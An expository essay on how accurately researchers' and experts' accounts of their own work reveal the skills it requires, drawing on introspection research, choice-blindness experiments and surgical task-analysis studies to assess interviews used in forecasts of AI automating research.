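# How well researchers' accounts of their own work reveal the skills it requires

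## What researchers' accounts are used for, and the terms needed

Scientists, mathematicians and engineers often describe their own work in interviews, surveys, memoirs and advice to students, and occasionally aloud while they are doing it. Supervisors use these descriptions to teach research. Occupational psychologists use them to write job descriptions, which employers consult when deciding whom to hire and what training to give. More recently, forecasters of artificial intelligence have asked researchers what an AI system would have to be able to do before it could carry out research itself. All these uses assume that people who do a job well can say what it requires. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far that is true of anyone. It is hard to test in research because much of the work is thinking, the work stretches over months, and the published paper usually leaves out how the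 result came about.

In a typical case, a machine-learning researcher tells an interviewer that the hard part of the job is having ideas, and that the rest (writing the code, running it, finding out why it crashed) is routine. A forecaster reads the interview and concludes that AI will take over the routine part first and will not do research until it learns to have ideas.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, though they described this as taking little time compared with engineering and debugging. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging. Owen used the interviews to list obstacles that AI would have to overcome, including open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026)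 interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described the same sequence, in which AI becomes good at programming first and at scientific discovery only later.

The conclusion may well be right, but people who know the field dispute both halves of it. One of Owen's interviewees denied that the coding was routine, and said that when nobody has done the thing before, writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make is part of doing good research. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, questions the other half in *Automating AI Research*. He thought in May 2026 that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but that it might not have to, because the field mostly advances when people take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks and fix it.

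### From the work to the machine

The forecaster's reasoning has four links:

1. The work as done, including the parts that took half a second and the parts that the researcher has never thought about.
2. What the researcher notices and remembers of that work, and puts into words.
3. The list of skills that somebody draws from those words.
4. The claim about what a machine needs.

The forecaster never sees the work itself and usually has only the researcher's account of it. This account is a *self-report*, which is anything a person says about their own work or thinking, whether in an interview, survey or memoir, or while doing the task. People give a *concurrent report* during the task, usually by thinking aloud, and a *retrospective report* afterwards, from memory.

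Researchers' accounts leave out some of the work. An *automated skill* is one so practised that it runs with little attention and leaves little to report. An experienced programmer may go straight to the faulty line and be unable to say how. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) sets out and tests the standard theory of thinking aloud, according to which people can report what passes through short-term memory, and automated processes leave little or no trace there. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people show in what they do but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. The two overlap, but knowledge can be tacit even when the work is not automatic. A mathematician can be aware that something is wrong with a proof, attend to it for an hour, and still be unable to say what raised the suspicion.

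Someone then has to turn the researchers' words into a list, often a *task list*, which breaks a job into separate pieces of work that people can rate or measure one at a time. For example, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, divides the research of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one. (O\*NET is a database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 American jobs.) Identifying the skills that tasks require takes a further inference. The task "monitor the training run", for instance, requires skill in recognizing which fluctuations in the curve deserve attention.

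Occupational psychologists have studied how to infer the skills a job requires from its tasks for decades, as part of job analysis. Morgeson and Campion (2000), in *Accuracy in job analysis*, distinguish three inferences that analysts tend to make together: that the task list represents the work, that the skill list represents the capabilities people draw on, and that the listed skills are needed for the listed tasks. Confidence in the third inference depends on both lists being right. They also point out that some of the mental activity in a job is not directly observable, and that abilities are harder to infer than knowledge or skills, because learned skills tend to show in observable behaviour. Both difficulties are probably worse for research than for most jobs.

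Morgeson and Campion assume a human worker throughout. The forecaster goes a step further and translates what a person needs into a *capability requirement*, which is something a system, human or machine, must be able to do for the work to get done.

### Three questions that look like one

Suppose a researcher says she found the fault in a failed training run by looking at the shape of the error curve and reasoning back to a badly chosen setting. Whether her account shows what debugging takes depends on three separate questions: whether she described the process correctly, whether that process is necessary for finding the fault, and whether a machine would need it.

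The researcher may have changed four settings more or less at random and worked out the explanation afterwards, in which case her description is wrong. Or her description may be right, but a colleague could have found the same fault by switching components off one at a time, with no theory of the curve. Even if every human needed to reason from the curve, a machine with plenty of computing time might instead try all the plausible settings overnight.

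The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has run something close to the overnight search. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he spent months tuning by hand a training setup for GPT-2, an early language model, and then let an autonomous agent work on it for one night. The agent found fine adjustments that he had missed, some of which interact in ways that people easily overlook. An honest account of his work would have described a feel for the settings that he built up slowly, but the agent evidently got further without spending months on the task. Karpathy limits the lesson to work with an objective measure of success, which excludes a good deal of research.

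The answers to the three questions can also differ in other ways. A researcher may be completely wrong about where an idea came from, but the project still needed one. She may also accurately describe a step that a machine could skip. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo to summarise the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways of communicating with one another. Less attention goes to the opposite case, in which a machine needs something that no researcher would think to mention because people mostly have it already. Owen lists reliability as an obstacle for AI, but few researchers would probably name it when explaining what makes them good at their jobs. Epoch AI also concedes that future systems might make progress by routes that do not resemble human research, in which case a list of human workflows "would completely miss the action".

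Some of the confusion comes from wording. "Choose which experiment to run next" states a requirement without specifying how to meet it, while "have a feel for which experiment will work" describes how people say they meet it. Forecasters often confuse the two, and this is easier to do with a phrase like "research taste", which researchers use to mean judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing or trusting.

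### How a report can be wrong

*Accuracy* is how closely a self-report matches either what the person did or what the work requires. A report can meet one of these standards and fail the other. For example, a researcher may correctly remember a long detour that contributed nothing to the work.

A report can omit a skill that the work relies on or include one that played no part. Russo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between errors of omission and errors of commission. They regard fabrication as usually more serious, because anyone who later analyses the report will treat the fabricated thought as real. People can fabricate without lying. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, summarises an argument by psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people explain their own responses using an implicit common-sense theory rather than by observing their minds.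 A scientist with a theory of how discoveries happen could, in good faith, report that theory as an account of their own work.

The remaining error is to name a real skill and give it the wrong weight. This error is hard to identify because "the hard part" can mean the part that feels most difficult, the part that takes the most hours, or the part on which success depends. Owen's interviewees, for example, rated ideas high on importance and low on time. A forecaster who weights skills by hours will conclude that automating the code would transform the job, while one who weights them by their effect on success will conclude that it would leave the most important part unchanged. Weights can be checked, at least in principle. *Job Analysis Ratings and Criterion-Related Validity* compares experts' ratings of how important various skills are with how well tests of those skills predict job performance.

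Errors in researchers' accounts affect forecasts in different ways. If researchers omit a skill, nobody checks whether AI has it, and AI looks closer to doing research than it is, unless it happens to have the skill. If they invent a skill, AI looks further away than it is, because forecasters wait for it to acquire something the work never needed. If they misjudge how much a skill matters, forecasters expect the bottleneck in the wrong place. Russo and colleagues ranked fabrication as a more serious fault than omission in the psychology laboratory, but that ranking may not apply to forecasting.

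### Finding something to check a report against

The easiest way to check a report is to ask the same person again or to ask someone else. This measures *consistency*, the extent to which repeated reports, or reports by different people on the same work, agree. *Job Analysis Ratings and Criterion-Related Validity* describes job analysis as a field that has largely inferred the accuracy of experts' judgements from the agreement between experts, without an outside criterion. But consistent reports can still be wrong. Morgeson and Campion warn that conformity can inflate agreement, and researchers who trained in the same departments and read the same memoirs have had many chances to absorb the same account of their work.

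Testing the accuracy of a researcher's account requires an independent record, meaning evidence about the work that does not depend on the researcher's memory or self-image. Russo and colleagues say it is nearly impossible to test whether a concurrent report is true without a second source of data on the same process, gathered at the same time. They add that the ideal source, a perfectly valid and detailed measure of the thinking itself, does not exist. Without an independent record, a report can still be evidence of how the work seems to the person doing it. *Introspection*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a similar method called heterophenomenology, in which the investigator treats what people say about their minds as data to analyse.

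A few partial records do exist. Recordings of laboratory meetings or of a researcher's screen preserve what happened and in what order. They can show who first proposed an explanation, or how many fixes a programmer tried before the one she remembers. They do not capture silent thought or anything that occurred to someone on the walk home.

Eye tracking records where a person looks, for how long and in what order. It is a good way to check a researcher's claim that she always reads the axes of a graph before the curve. It doesn't directly show what she made of the axes, and people can look straight at something without taking it in. Russo and colleagues considered eye movements and the visible moves in certain puzzles as possible checks on thinking aloud, and judged that neither reveals as much detail as speech.

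Notebooks cover weeks or years, and their main strength is that each entry is dated. If the dates are secure, nobody can have revised an earlier guess to fit a later result. But the researcher chose what to write down, so a notebook is still partly a self-report, though an early one. Work logs, such as the history of changes to a body of code or the queue of jobs on a computing cluster, accumulate without anyone deciding what is worth noting. Epoch AI suggests sorting companies' internal logs of AI use under headings like "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". A log of cluster jobs can show that an experiment ran on a given night, but not why anybody wanted it, and it doesn't record conversations at a whiteboard. The records that depend least on the researcher tend to contain the least about what the researcher was thinking, and no choice of instrument quite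 removes this trade-off.

Test performance is a different kind of evidence, because it bears on whether a skill matters to the result and need not show how the person used it. The test has to isolate one part of the work, as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does for the choice of experiments. The human expert or AI model being tested only describes experiments and interprets their results. A second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments, and the main score depends on how much computing time the expert or model needs to reach a given result. Differences in coding ability therefore have little effect on the score. Because people and AI models take the same test, it can also provide evidence of what a model can do, which a recording of a human at work cannot.

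Such a test shows little about how anyone chose the experiments, and its results apply to tasks like the ones it includes. Jaffe and Sherburn picked tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to verify. They also set the research problem in advance, so a high score doesn't show whether the same person or model could have found a problem worth solving. Finding one may be a large part of what researchers mean when they say that the ideas are the hard part.

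## How people produce reports on their own thinking

A researcher who tells an interviewer that ideas are the hard part of her work may be remembering particular days when she was stuck, generalising from the two or three projects that come to mind, or repeating what people in her field usually say about research. Her words would be the same in each case, but their value as evidence depends on how she arrived at them.

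Two papers have shaped much of the debate about how people report on their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, claimed that people who explain their own judgements mostly infer a plausible cause rather than recall the mental process. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report what they were attending to if someone asks soon enough and for the right information. The two positions disagree less than these summaries suggest.

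### From attention to speech

In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report only what they attend to, which enters short-term memory. Short-term memory holds about four familiar items at once, a small part of what reaches the senses or what long-term memory could supply.

Some kinds of thinking leave much more in short-term memory than others. Someone who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the answer from long-term memory and can say almost nothing about how she got it. If she multiplies 17 by 45 in her head, she produces intermediate results (a carried 3, then 315, then 765) and can report most of them. Recognition is more like adding 3 and 4. It can take less than a tenth of a second, and it produces a name or a judgment without the features that led to it. On this account, short-term memory keeps track of steps that last a second or two, but not shorter ones.

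People also cannot report the intermediate steps of a skill that has become automatic. Ericsson and Simon compare such a skill to a compiled computer program, which typically runs about ten times faster than it did before compilation but no longer shows its intermediate results. A beginner can therefore sometimes describe steps that an expert cannot.

Information soon leaves short-term memory. Repeatedly subtracting 7 from a number for a few seconds can erase its earlier contents. Storing a new item in long-term memory takes about eight to ten seconds of processing, so a thought that passes quickly and prompts the next one may leave nothing to retrieve. A person who is asked about their thinking later has to search long-term memory using whatever cue the question provides. A vague cue can bring back a related episode instead of the right one, and memories of many similar episodes interfere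 with each other.

The researcher who traced a failed training run to a badly chosen setting by looking at the error curve may have seen hundreds of such curves. If so, she probably recognised the shape, and the features she responded to never reached short-term memory. The thought "that setting is too high" did reach it, and she could have said it aloud. If she then spent ten minutes checking the setting, she will probably remember the check. After six months and two hundred similar runs, she may remember only that a setting was wrong and reconstruct the rest.

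Inference comes in during the reconstruction. Ericsson and Simon list several ways people might answer a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" They might recall the procedure they followed directly. They might remember a few episodes and generalise, or do one of the tasks again in their heads and describe that. Or they might draw on general knowledge of how such tasks ought to be done, so their answer may not closely match what they did. A listener usually can't tell how the speaker arrived at the answer, and Ericsson and Simon see no reason to think the speaker can either.

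The wording of the question matters for the same reason. If an interviewer asks someone whether she used a particular subgoal, she could say yes without remembering anything. If she names the subgoal unprompted while describing what she did, she is more likely to be remembering it.

### The stockings and the two cords

Nisbett and Wilson had more direct evidence that people fill gaps without noticing. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked directly whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people through the smell of the garments.

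Their other famous example is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. Most people easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension, but not the fourth, which was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically found the fourth solution within 45 seconds.

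Maier then asked how they had got the idea. Most gave answers like "It just dawned on me". One psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Before the useful hint, some people saw Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be of no help. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

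The useless hint is more worrying for anyone studying research. The people who forgot the swinging cord left out a cause, but those who credited the twirled weight named something that hadn't helped them. Their explanation was also plausible, because a weight on a string looks like the source of an idea about tying a weight to a string.

A further study by Nisbett and Wilson makes it harder to argue that people in the stockings and cord studies simply failed to notice or remember the influence. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such sets, memorising the relevant pair raised the frequency of the target answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent,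 or that their mothers used it. Similarly, a scientist who has an idea a few days after reading a related paper could remember the paper well and still not connect the two.

People also blame things that had no effect. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating.

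Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people pick up many of their theories about causes from their culture. If so, an outsider who shares the culture should give much the same answers as they do. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on a job applicant. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other women saw no file and said only how such details would influence them.

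The readers' reports of how the details affected their judgments of the applicant's intelligence correlated at .94 with the real effects. The outsiders, who had read nothing, did slightly better at .98. For judgments of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the readers' reports had little relation to the real effects (correlations of −.31, .14 and .11), and the outsiders' guesses again closely resembled the readers' reports. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than one an outsider could produce from a general description.

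### How far the objections reach

Ericsson and Simon approvingly cite a critique by Smith and Miller (1978), who objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. The original correlations look fragile because each seems to rest on averages for just five details. With five points, a correlation near zero is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

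*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that an analysis of demand characteristics (cues about what the experimenter wants to hear) undermines their own data. Nisbett and Wilson had already accepted that people in the stockings study might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also said that they had deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. But they added that they had been no better at predicting the effects than the participants were at reporting them.

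Ericsson and Simon mainly object that researchers rarely asked people in these studies to remember anything. Many of the studies compared one group with another, and no participant could recall why she behaved differently from people in a condition she never saw. Similarly, the position effect appears only when the choices of 52 people are added up, so a shopper may have told the truth about looking at the knit and thinking it fine. Other questions were about what people would have done in different circumstances, or came after the thought had left short-term memory.

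Ericsson and Simon also reread Maier. The people who described the pendulum solution as arriving in one step did not mention the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. In their view, the sight of the swinging cord led so directly to the solution that it stayed in short-term memory only for a moment. This explains the forgetting fairly well. It explains less well why some people credited the useless hint, which Ericsson and Simon have to explain as inference, as Nisbett and Wilson already had.

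The two sides agree on a good deal. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel, what they plan and some intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon say their own model predicts that people can report almost exactly these things. Haeffel and Howard (2010), in *Self-Report*, complain that psychologists cite Nisbett and Wilson as condemning all self-report, although Nisbett and Wilson criticised reports of mental processes, not of content such as beliefs and plans. Haeffel and Howard add that when a report disagrees with a behavioural measure, the measure may be at fault. In several studies that checked both against a set of other indicators, the self-reports usually did better. So a researcher's account isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with her work log.

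Asking whether research requires a given skill means asking whether the work would have succeeded without it, which is a causal question. Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that people have no memory that would answer causal questions. So even if researchers remember their work accurately, they must infer the answer they give a forecaster about the skills it required.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

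In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet nobody was continuing its experiments. Their own method, *choice blindness*, has the advantage that the experimenter knows for certain that some of the participants' explanations are false.

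Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, describe the original experiment of 2005. It had 120 participants, who saw fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. In three of those six cases, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen. People noticed the swap at once in 13% of cases. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure rose to 26%. Anyone who spotted one swap became suspicious of the rest, and with those later trials excluded, about 80% of swaps went undetected. A second experiment with 80 people had a similar detection rate, 27.5%.

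People who didn't notice that the photographs had been swapped explained why they preferred a face they had actually rejected. These explanations did not differ significantly from explanations of real choices in certainty, detail, emotion or complexity. Johansson and colleagues inferred that people may construct their reasons even when nobody has tricked them. That may be right, but the explanations may also be similar because people who are asked for reasons while holding a photograph just describe the photograph, whichever one it is.

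It is also uncertain how many people really fail to notice. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports three experiments in which people were more likely to mention the mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable, so some people may stay silent because they trust the experimenter more than themselves. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured pupil size and present evidence that some people detect the change without reporting it. But Vogel found in a thesis at Lund University that people still miss false feedback when the experimenter has told them to look for it, so politeness probably can't account for the whole effect.

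Petitmengin and colleagues asked whether a better interview would help. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, using the same photographs, and again swapped three of the fifteen choices. For two of the three, they asked the usual question. For the other, they returned the photograph face down and conducted an "elicitation interview" of 17 to 45 minutes before letting the student turn it over. The interviewer asked the student to go back to the moment of choosing, to see the two pictures again and to hear the question. He then asked what happened, and what happened next, in increasing detail. He never asked why, because people tend to answer that question with justifications, and he avoided suggesting anything about the faces.

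Students detected 80% of the swaps (20 of 25) after this interview and 33% (16 of 48) without it. When asked the ordinary question, they talked about the faces, saying for instance that one was smiling, but after the interview they described what they had done, such as looking at the whole face and then zooming in on the mouth, or keeping one face in mind and superimposing it on the other.

The difference is large, but several things could have produced it. The interviewer knew which cards he had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this by saying that the original experiment worked the same way, and they checked the recordings for hints about the faces. The students also spent at least a quarter of an hour recalling the chosen face before they saw the wrong one, whereas in the ordinary condition the wrong face appeared immediately. The 80% also includes people who spoke up only afterwards,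 some of them after learning of the trick. The immediate detection rate was 32%, compared with 10% in the ordinary condition.

The result also doesn't show that people can access their own decision processes. The interview clearly improved their memory of which face they chose, but whether it improved their knowledge of what made them choose it is still open. A student who says that she zoomed in on the mouth may be right, but the experiment had no independent record of where she looked.

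*Refining our understanding of choice* (2015) takes up an old view that people confabulate, or sincerely make things up, to fill gaps in memory. If so, someone who remembers the important features of her choice has no need to invent reasons for a choice she didn't make. Inventing reasons can also affect later preferences. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in choice-blindness studies have shown an increased preference for the option they first rejected. A scientist who has explained several times why she picked a project could likewise come to hold the reasons she gave.

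### Reporting while the work is going on

Thinking aloud avoids much of the trouble with memory, since people report each thought while they are having it. Ericsson and Simon found close agreement between such reports and behaviour in simple tasks. In one card-sorting experiment, people said where they would put each card and then did something else on only 11 of 34,408 trials. In a 1937 study they also cite, people who solved block puzzles while thinking aloud sometimes reported a sudden insight, but the recordings always contained the steps that led up to it. Scientists' stories of ideas that came from nowhere are nearly all retrospective, and some were told many years later.

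Thinking aloud may change how people think. Ericsson and Simon expected this to depend on what the experimenter asks for. People who voice a thought that is already in words have nothing extra to do. Putting a mental image into words takes time but should leave the course of thought alone. Explaining or justifying each step may change it, because the speaker has to attend to things she would otherwise have ignored.

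Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later tested this in a meta-analysis of 94 studies that compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the task in silence. Plain thinking aloud had an effect on performance indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −.03), although it tended to slow people down. Asking for descriptions and explanations did change performance, usually for the better. When performance improves, the recording shows a more careful process than the person would normally use.

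Having to explain their thinking may be especially likely to change how skilled workers think. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which clinical psychologists judged patients' profiles twice. Those who had to talk through the second round, with an experimenter asking for more explanation, took two or three times as long as those who worked in silence. They also seem to have weighed the information differently. Ericsson and Simon think the psychologists had been relying on quick recognition, and that having to explain themselves pushed them into slower reasoning. An observer who makes a senior researcher justify every step may therefore record a way of working that she gave up years ago.

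People also tend to go quiet when a task gets difficult, which is usually when an observer most wants to hear from them. And they can't report some of what they do because they aren't yet aware of it. Siegler and Stern (1998) gave second-grade children problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, where the answer is the first number. They timed each answer and then asked the child how they got it. Nearly 90% of the children began answering too fast to have added and subtracted, while still saying they had. They reported the shortcut only later. The timing shows that the children used the strategy before they could describe it, and without the timing their accounts would have seemed accurate.

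The children were young and the strategy was very simple, so the percentage may not apply to scientists. But a researcher could well start avoiding a certain kind of experiment before she has any idea why. If she describes her methods during that period, she will still describe the old ones.

In every task they tried, Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or fabrication in retrospective reports, which people give after finishing the task. They concluded that investigators should check the validity of reports in each case rather than assume it based on a theory, including Ericsson and Simon's.

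### What this implies for research work

Almost none of this evidence comes from researchers working on their own problems. *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010) comes close. It found that psychologists' explanations of their own problem-solving in a simulated study were largely inaccurate. For the most part, we have to infer from the theories what to expect of researchers.

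If Ericsson and Simon's model is right, researchers should be able to describe slow, deliberate work well while they are doing it, such as the hypothesis they are testing, the case they have just ruled out, or the next step in a derivation. They should be poor at explaining how they saw that a graph looked wrong. A junior colleague who still reads the graph feature by feature might explain this better, despite being less skilled at reading it. Researchers' accounts of a year-long project should have little detail and be rather tidy, with many similar days merged into one.

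Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report their thinking accurately where training had given them explicit rules and feedback on whether they were following them, as with car mechanics diagnosing ignition trouble. Researchers should therefore be reliable about what they were formally taught, such as when to add a control group, and less reliable about influences that seem too trivial to matter. Nisbett and Wilson also suggest that people look for large causes to explain large effects, so researchers will credit a major discovery to vision or persistence even if it depended on a default setting that nobody had thought to change. Researchers will also rarely mention things that did not happen, such as an experiment nobody ran.

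The theory also suggests a way to test whether agreement among researchers comes from doing the work or from a shared picture of it. One could ask science journalists or first-year students what research requires. If their lists matched the researchers', the researchers might still be correct, but there would be no sign that they had learned what research requires by doing it.

The interviews that forecasters rely on mostly elicit the kind of report that is least reliable according to both theories. To answer "What does your work involve?", researchers have to generalise over years, and to answer "What would an AI need in order to do it?", they have to imagine a situation that nobody has been in. They can still answer intelligently, but their answers are informed opinions about research rather than observations of their own thinking.

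| Feature of the thinking | How well people can report it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Current hypothesis, goal or intermediate result | Well, if they think aloud or answer at once | It is in short-term memory (Ericsson and Simon) |
| Plans, beliefs and feelings | Usually well | Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know these better than observers do |
| Mental images and spatial reasoning | In part | Speakers have to translate them into words, and some get lost |
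| Steps taken weeks or months ago | Badly | Memory is patchy and inference fills the gaps |
| What caused a choice or an idea | Badly, unless the cause is obvious or part of formal training | People judge which causes are plausible (Nisbett and Wilson) |
| What the work requires in general | Badly, or at least unverifiably | Memories mix with ideas about how one ought to work |
| A strategy that has only just come into use | Sometimes not at all | Use can come before awareness (Siegler and Stern) |
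| Cues behind instant recognition, and steps of an automated skill | Not at all, apart from the result | They never enter short-term memory (Ericsson and Simon) |

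## What experts leave out, and what structured interviews recover

Feldon's study of psychology researchers is the most direct check of researchers' accounts against what they did. Supervisors mostly teach research by explaining how they do it themselves, and Feldon suspected that students find it hard to learn partly because these explanations are wrong. He had researchers with different amounts of experience design experiments in a simulation and analyse the data, then compared their explanations with how they had solved the problems. The explanations were largely inaccurate, and they contained more inaccurate statements where the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the phenomenon or taking stock of the situation.

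The finding about abstract thinking probably matters more for forecasting, because researchers tend to mean abstract thinking when they call ideas the hard part. It also fits slightly poorly with Ericsson and Simon's model, in which people should be able to report slow, deliberate thought fairly well. Mental models may be an exception because much of a model isn't in words. But there are also more mundane explanations. If the frequencies are raw counts, people who did and said more would score higher on both. And a simulation can record which variables someone manipulated but not their mental model, so judging a statement about that model to be inaccurate takes more interpretation.

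In the conference paper *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, Feldon (2007) found that researchers left out at least 48% of the steps they took to design studies and evaluate results, although they described their overall strategies clearly. Some started from a strong theoretical prediction and compared the results with it. Others started with a complicated exploratory design, hoping that a pattern would suggest a hypothesis, and still others kept every design as simple as possible and interpreted the results cumulatively.

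The 48% is a share of the steps that the participants took. The better-known figures on what experts omit come mostly from surgery and are shares of a reference list that investigators compiled by interviewing surgeons.

### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Surgery is very different from research, but omissions from surgeons' accounts are easier to count because a procedure is short, has an agreed purpose and can be filmed.

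In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera) to junior doctors, and told them to think aloud and describe every step and decision. Each surgeon then went through the procedure again from memory. Finally, each took part in a *cognitive task analysis*, one of a family of structured interview and observation methods for finding the decisions, cues and knowledge a task relies on. Here, the investigator reviewed the films and questioned the surgeons about their thinking. The researchers used the interviews to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a shorter list of decisions, then counted how many of these the surgeons had covered while teaching.

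All three surgeons had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. The most thorough one mentioned 61% of the steps, and the others 50% and 46%. When Sullivan and colleagues counted only the steps each surgeon explained how to do, the figures fell to 50%, 26% and 30%. The surgeons described 43%, 38% and 25% of the decisions.

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automated skill, and say that experts have lost access to what they leave out. That can't be true of everything on the checklist, which includes obtaining the patient's consent, checking that the equipment works and positioning the patient. Surgeons know they do these things, but may not have mentioned them because they had already done them or because the junior doctor could see them happening. The number of decisions is also uncertain. The text of the paper gives 14, but the abstract and the printed list have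 16, and scores of 25% and 38% are possible with 16 items but not with 14.

The same research programme later used a better reference list. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. The investigators filmed three experts teaching the procedure, then interviewed them and three surgeons who had not been filmed teaching it. They compiled what they called a gold standard of 46 steps, made up of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

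While teaching, the experts left out an average of 60% of the list: 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The list had only five decisions, so the last figure would have fallen to 53% if each expert had mentioned one more. The experts explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. The interviews recovered some of what was missing. The experts covered 44% of the list when they described the procedure from memory without prompting, and the interviewer's questions raised this to 66%.

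### Where the 70% comes from

Writers on training often state that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they explain a complex task. Yates, Feldon and Clark make this claim about experts in general in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a description of a course for educational researchers.

One source for the figure is *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), in which Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons to explain how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. Four explained it from memory, and five used instruments and visual aids. The tenth, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting protocol. The surgeons who had no help omitted nearly 70% of the necessary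 decision steps.

Only one surgeon was interviewed, so the difference could be due to the method or to that surgeon. If the approved protocol was also the standard for judging the other nine, the interviewed surgeon's description was bound to look the most complete. Clark and colleagues also report that cognitive task analysis was about 70% more complete and accurate than unaided recall. This figure is easily confused with the other 70%, but it measures a different quantity.

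Later writers have extended the figure beyond what the surgical studies measured. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* applies it to medical experts in general and adds that the missing knowledge is mostly unconscious. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* gives the inverse, saying that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30% of their automated decisions and strategies. But the surgical investigators counted decisions on a list, not automated decisions, and the surgeons could have left them out for any number of reasons.

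The paper on neonatal resuscitation also states that training increased the number of steps described by an average of 22% over unprompted teaching. This figure seems to be the difference between 44% and 66% in the cricothyrotomy study, which compared two phases of an interview and involved no training. The experts in that study went from describing 20 steps to 31, a relative increase of 55%.

The idea that experts leave out a measurable share of what they know predates these studies. Sullivan and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Chao and Salvendy on tasks that included debugging. Its title describes the percentage of procedural knowledge acquired "as a function of the number of experts". Most of these figures have a related weakness, because one expert's score can depend on how many others the investigators ask.

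### When experts simply work differently

If investigators build the reference list by pooling several experts' accounts, any step that one expert uses and another doesn't will count as an omission by the second.

Suppose three researchers each debug a training run in 20 steps. Twelve of the steps are common to all three, and each researcher has eight of her own. All three describe every step they take. The pooled list has 12 + (3 × 8) = 36 steps, so each researcher seems to have covered 56% of the task and omitted 44%, although nobody has forgotten anything. With six such researchers, the list grows to 60 steps and the apparent omission to 67%.

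Now suppose that each of the original three researchers does leave out 30% of her steps and describes 14. Measured against the list of 36, she has omitted 61%, about twice the true figure. If the investigators keep only the 12 steps that everyone uses, and people forget shared steps as often as their own, the measured omission falls to the correct 30%. But that list excludes the steps that only one researcher has worked out, which may be the most useful ones.

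Pooling can also hide omissions. If all three researchers look at the same part of the curve first without being aware of it, that step is missing from both their descriptions and the reference list, which makes the measured omission too low.

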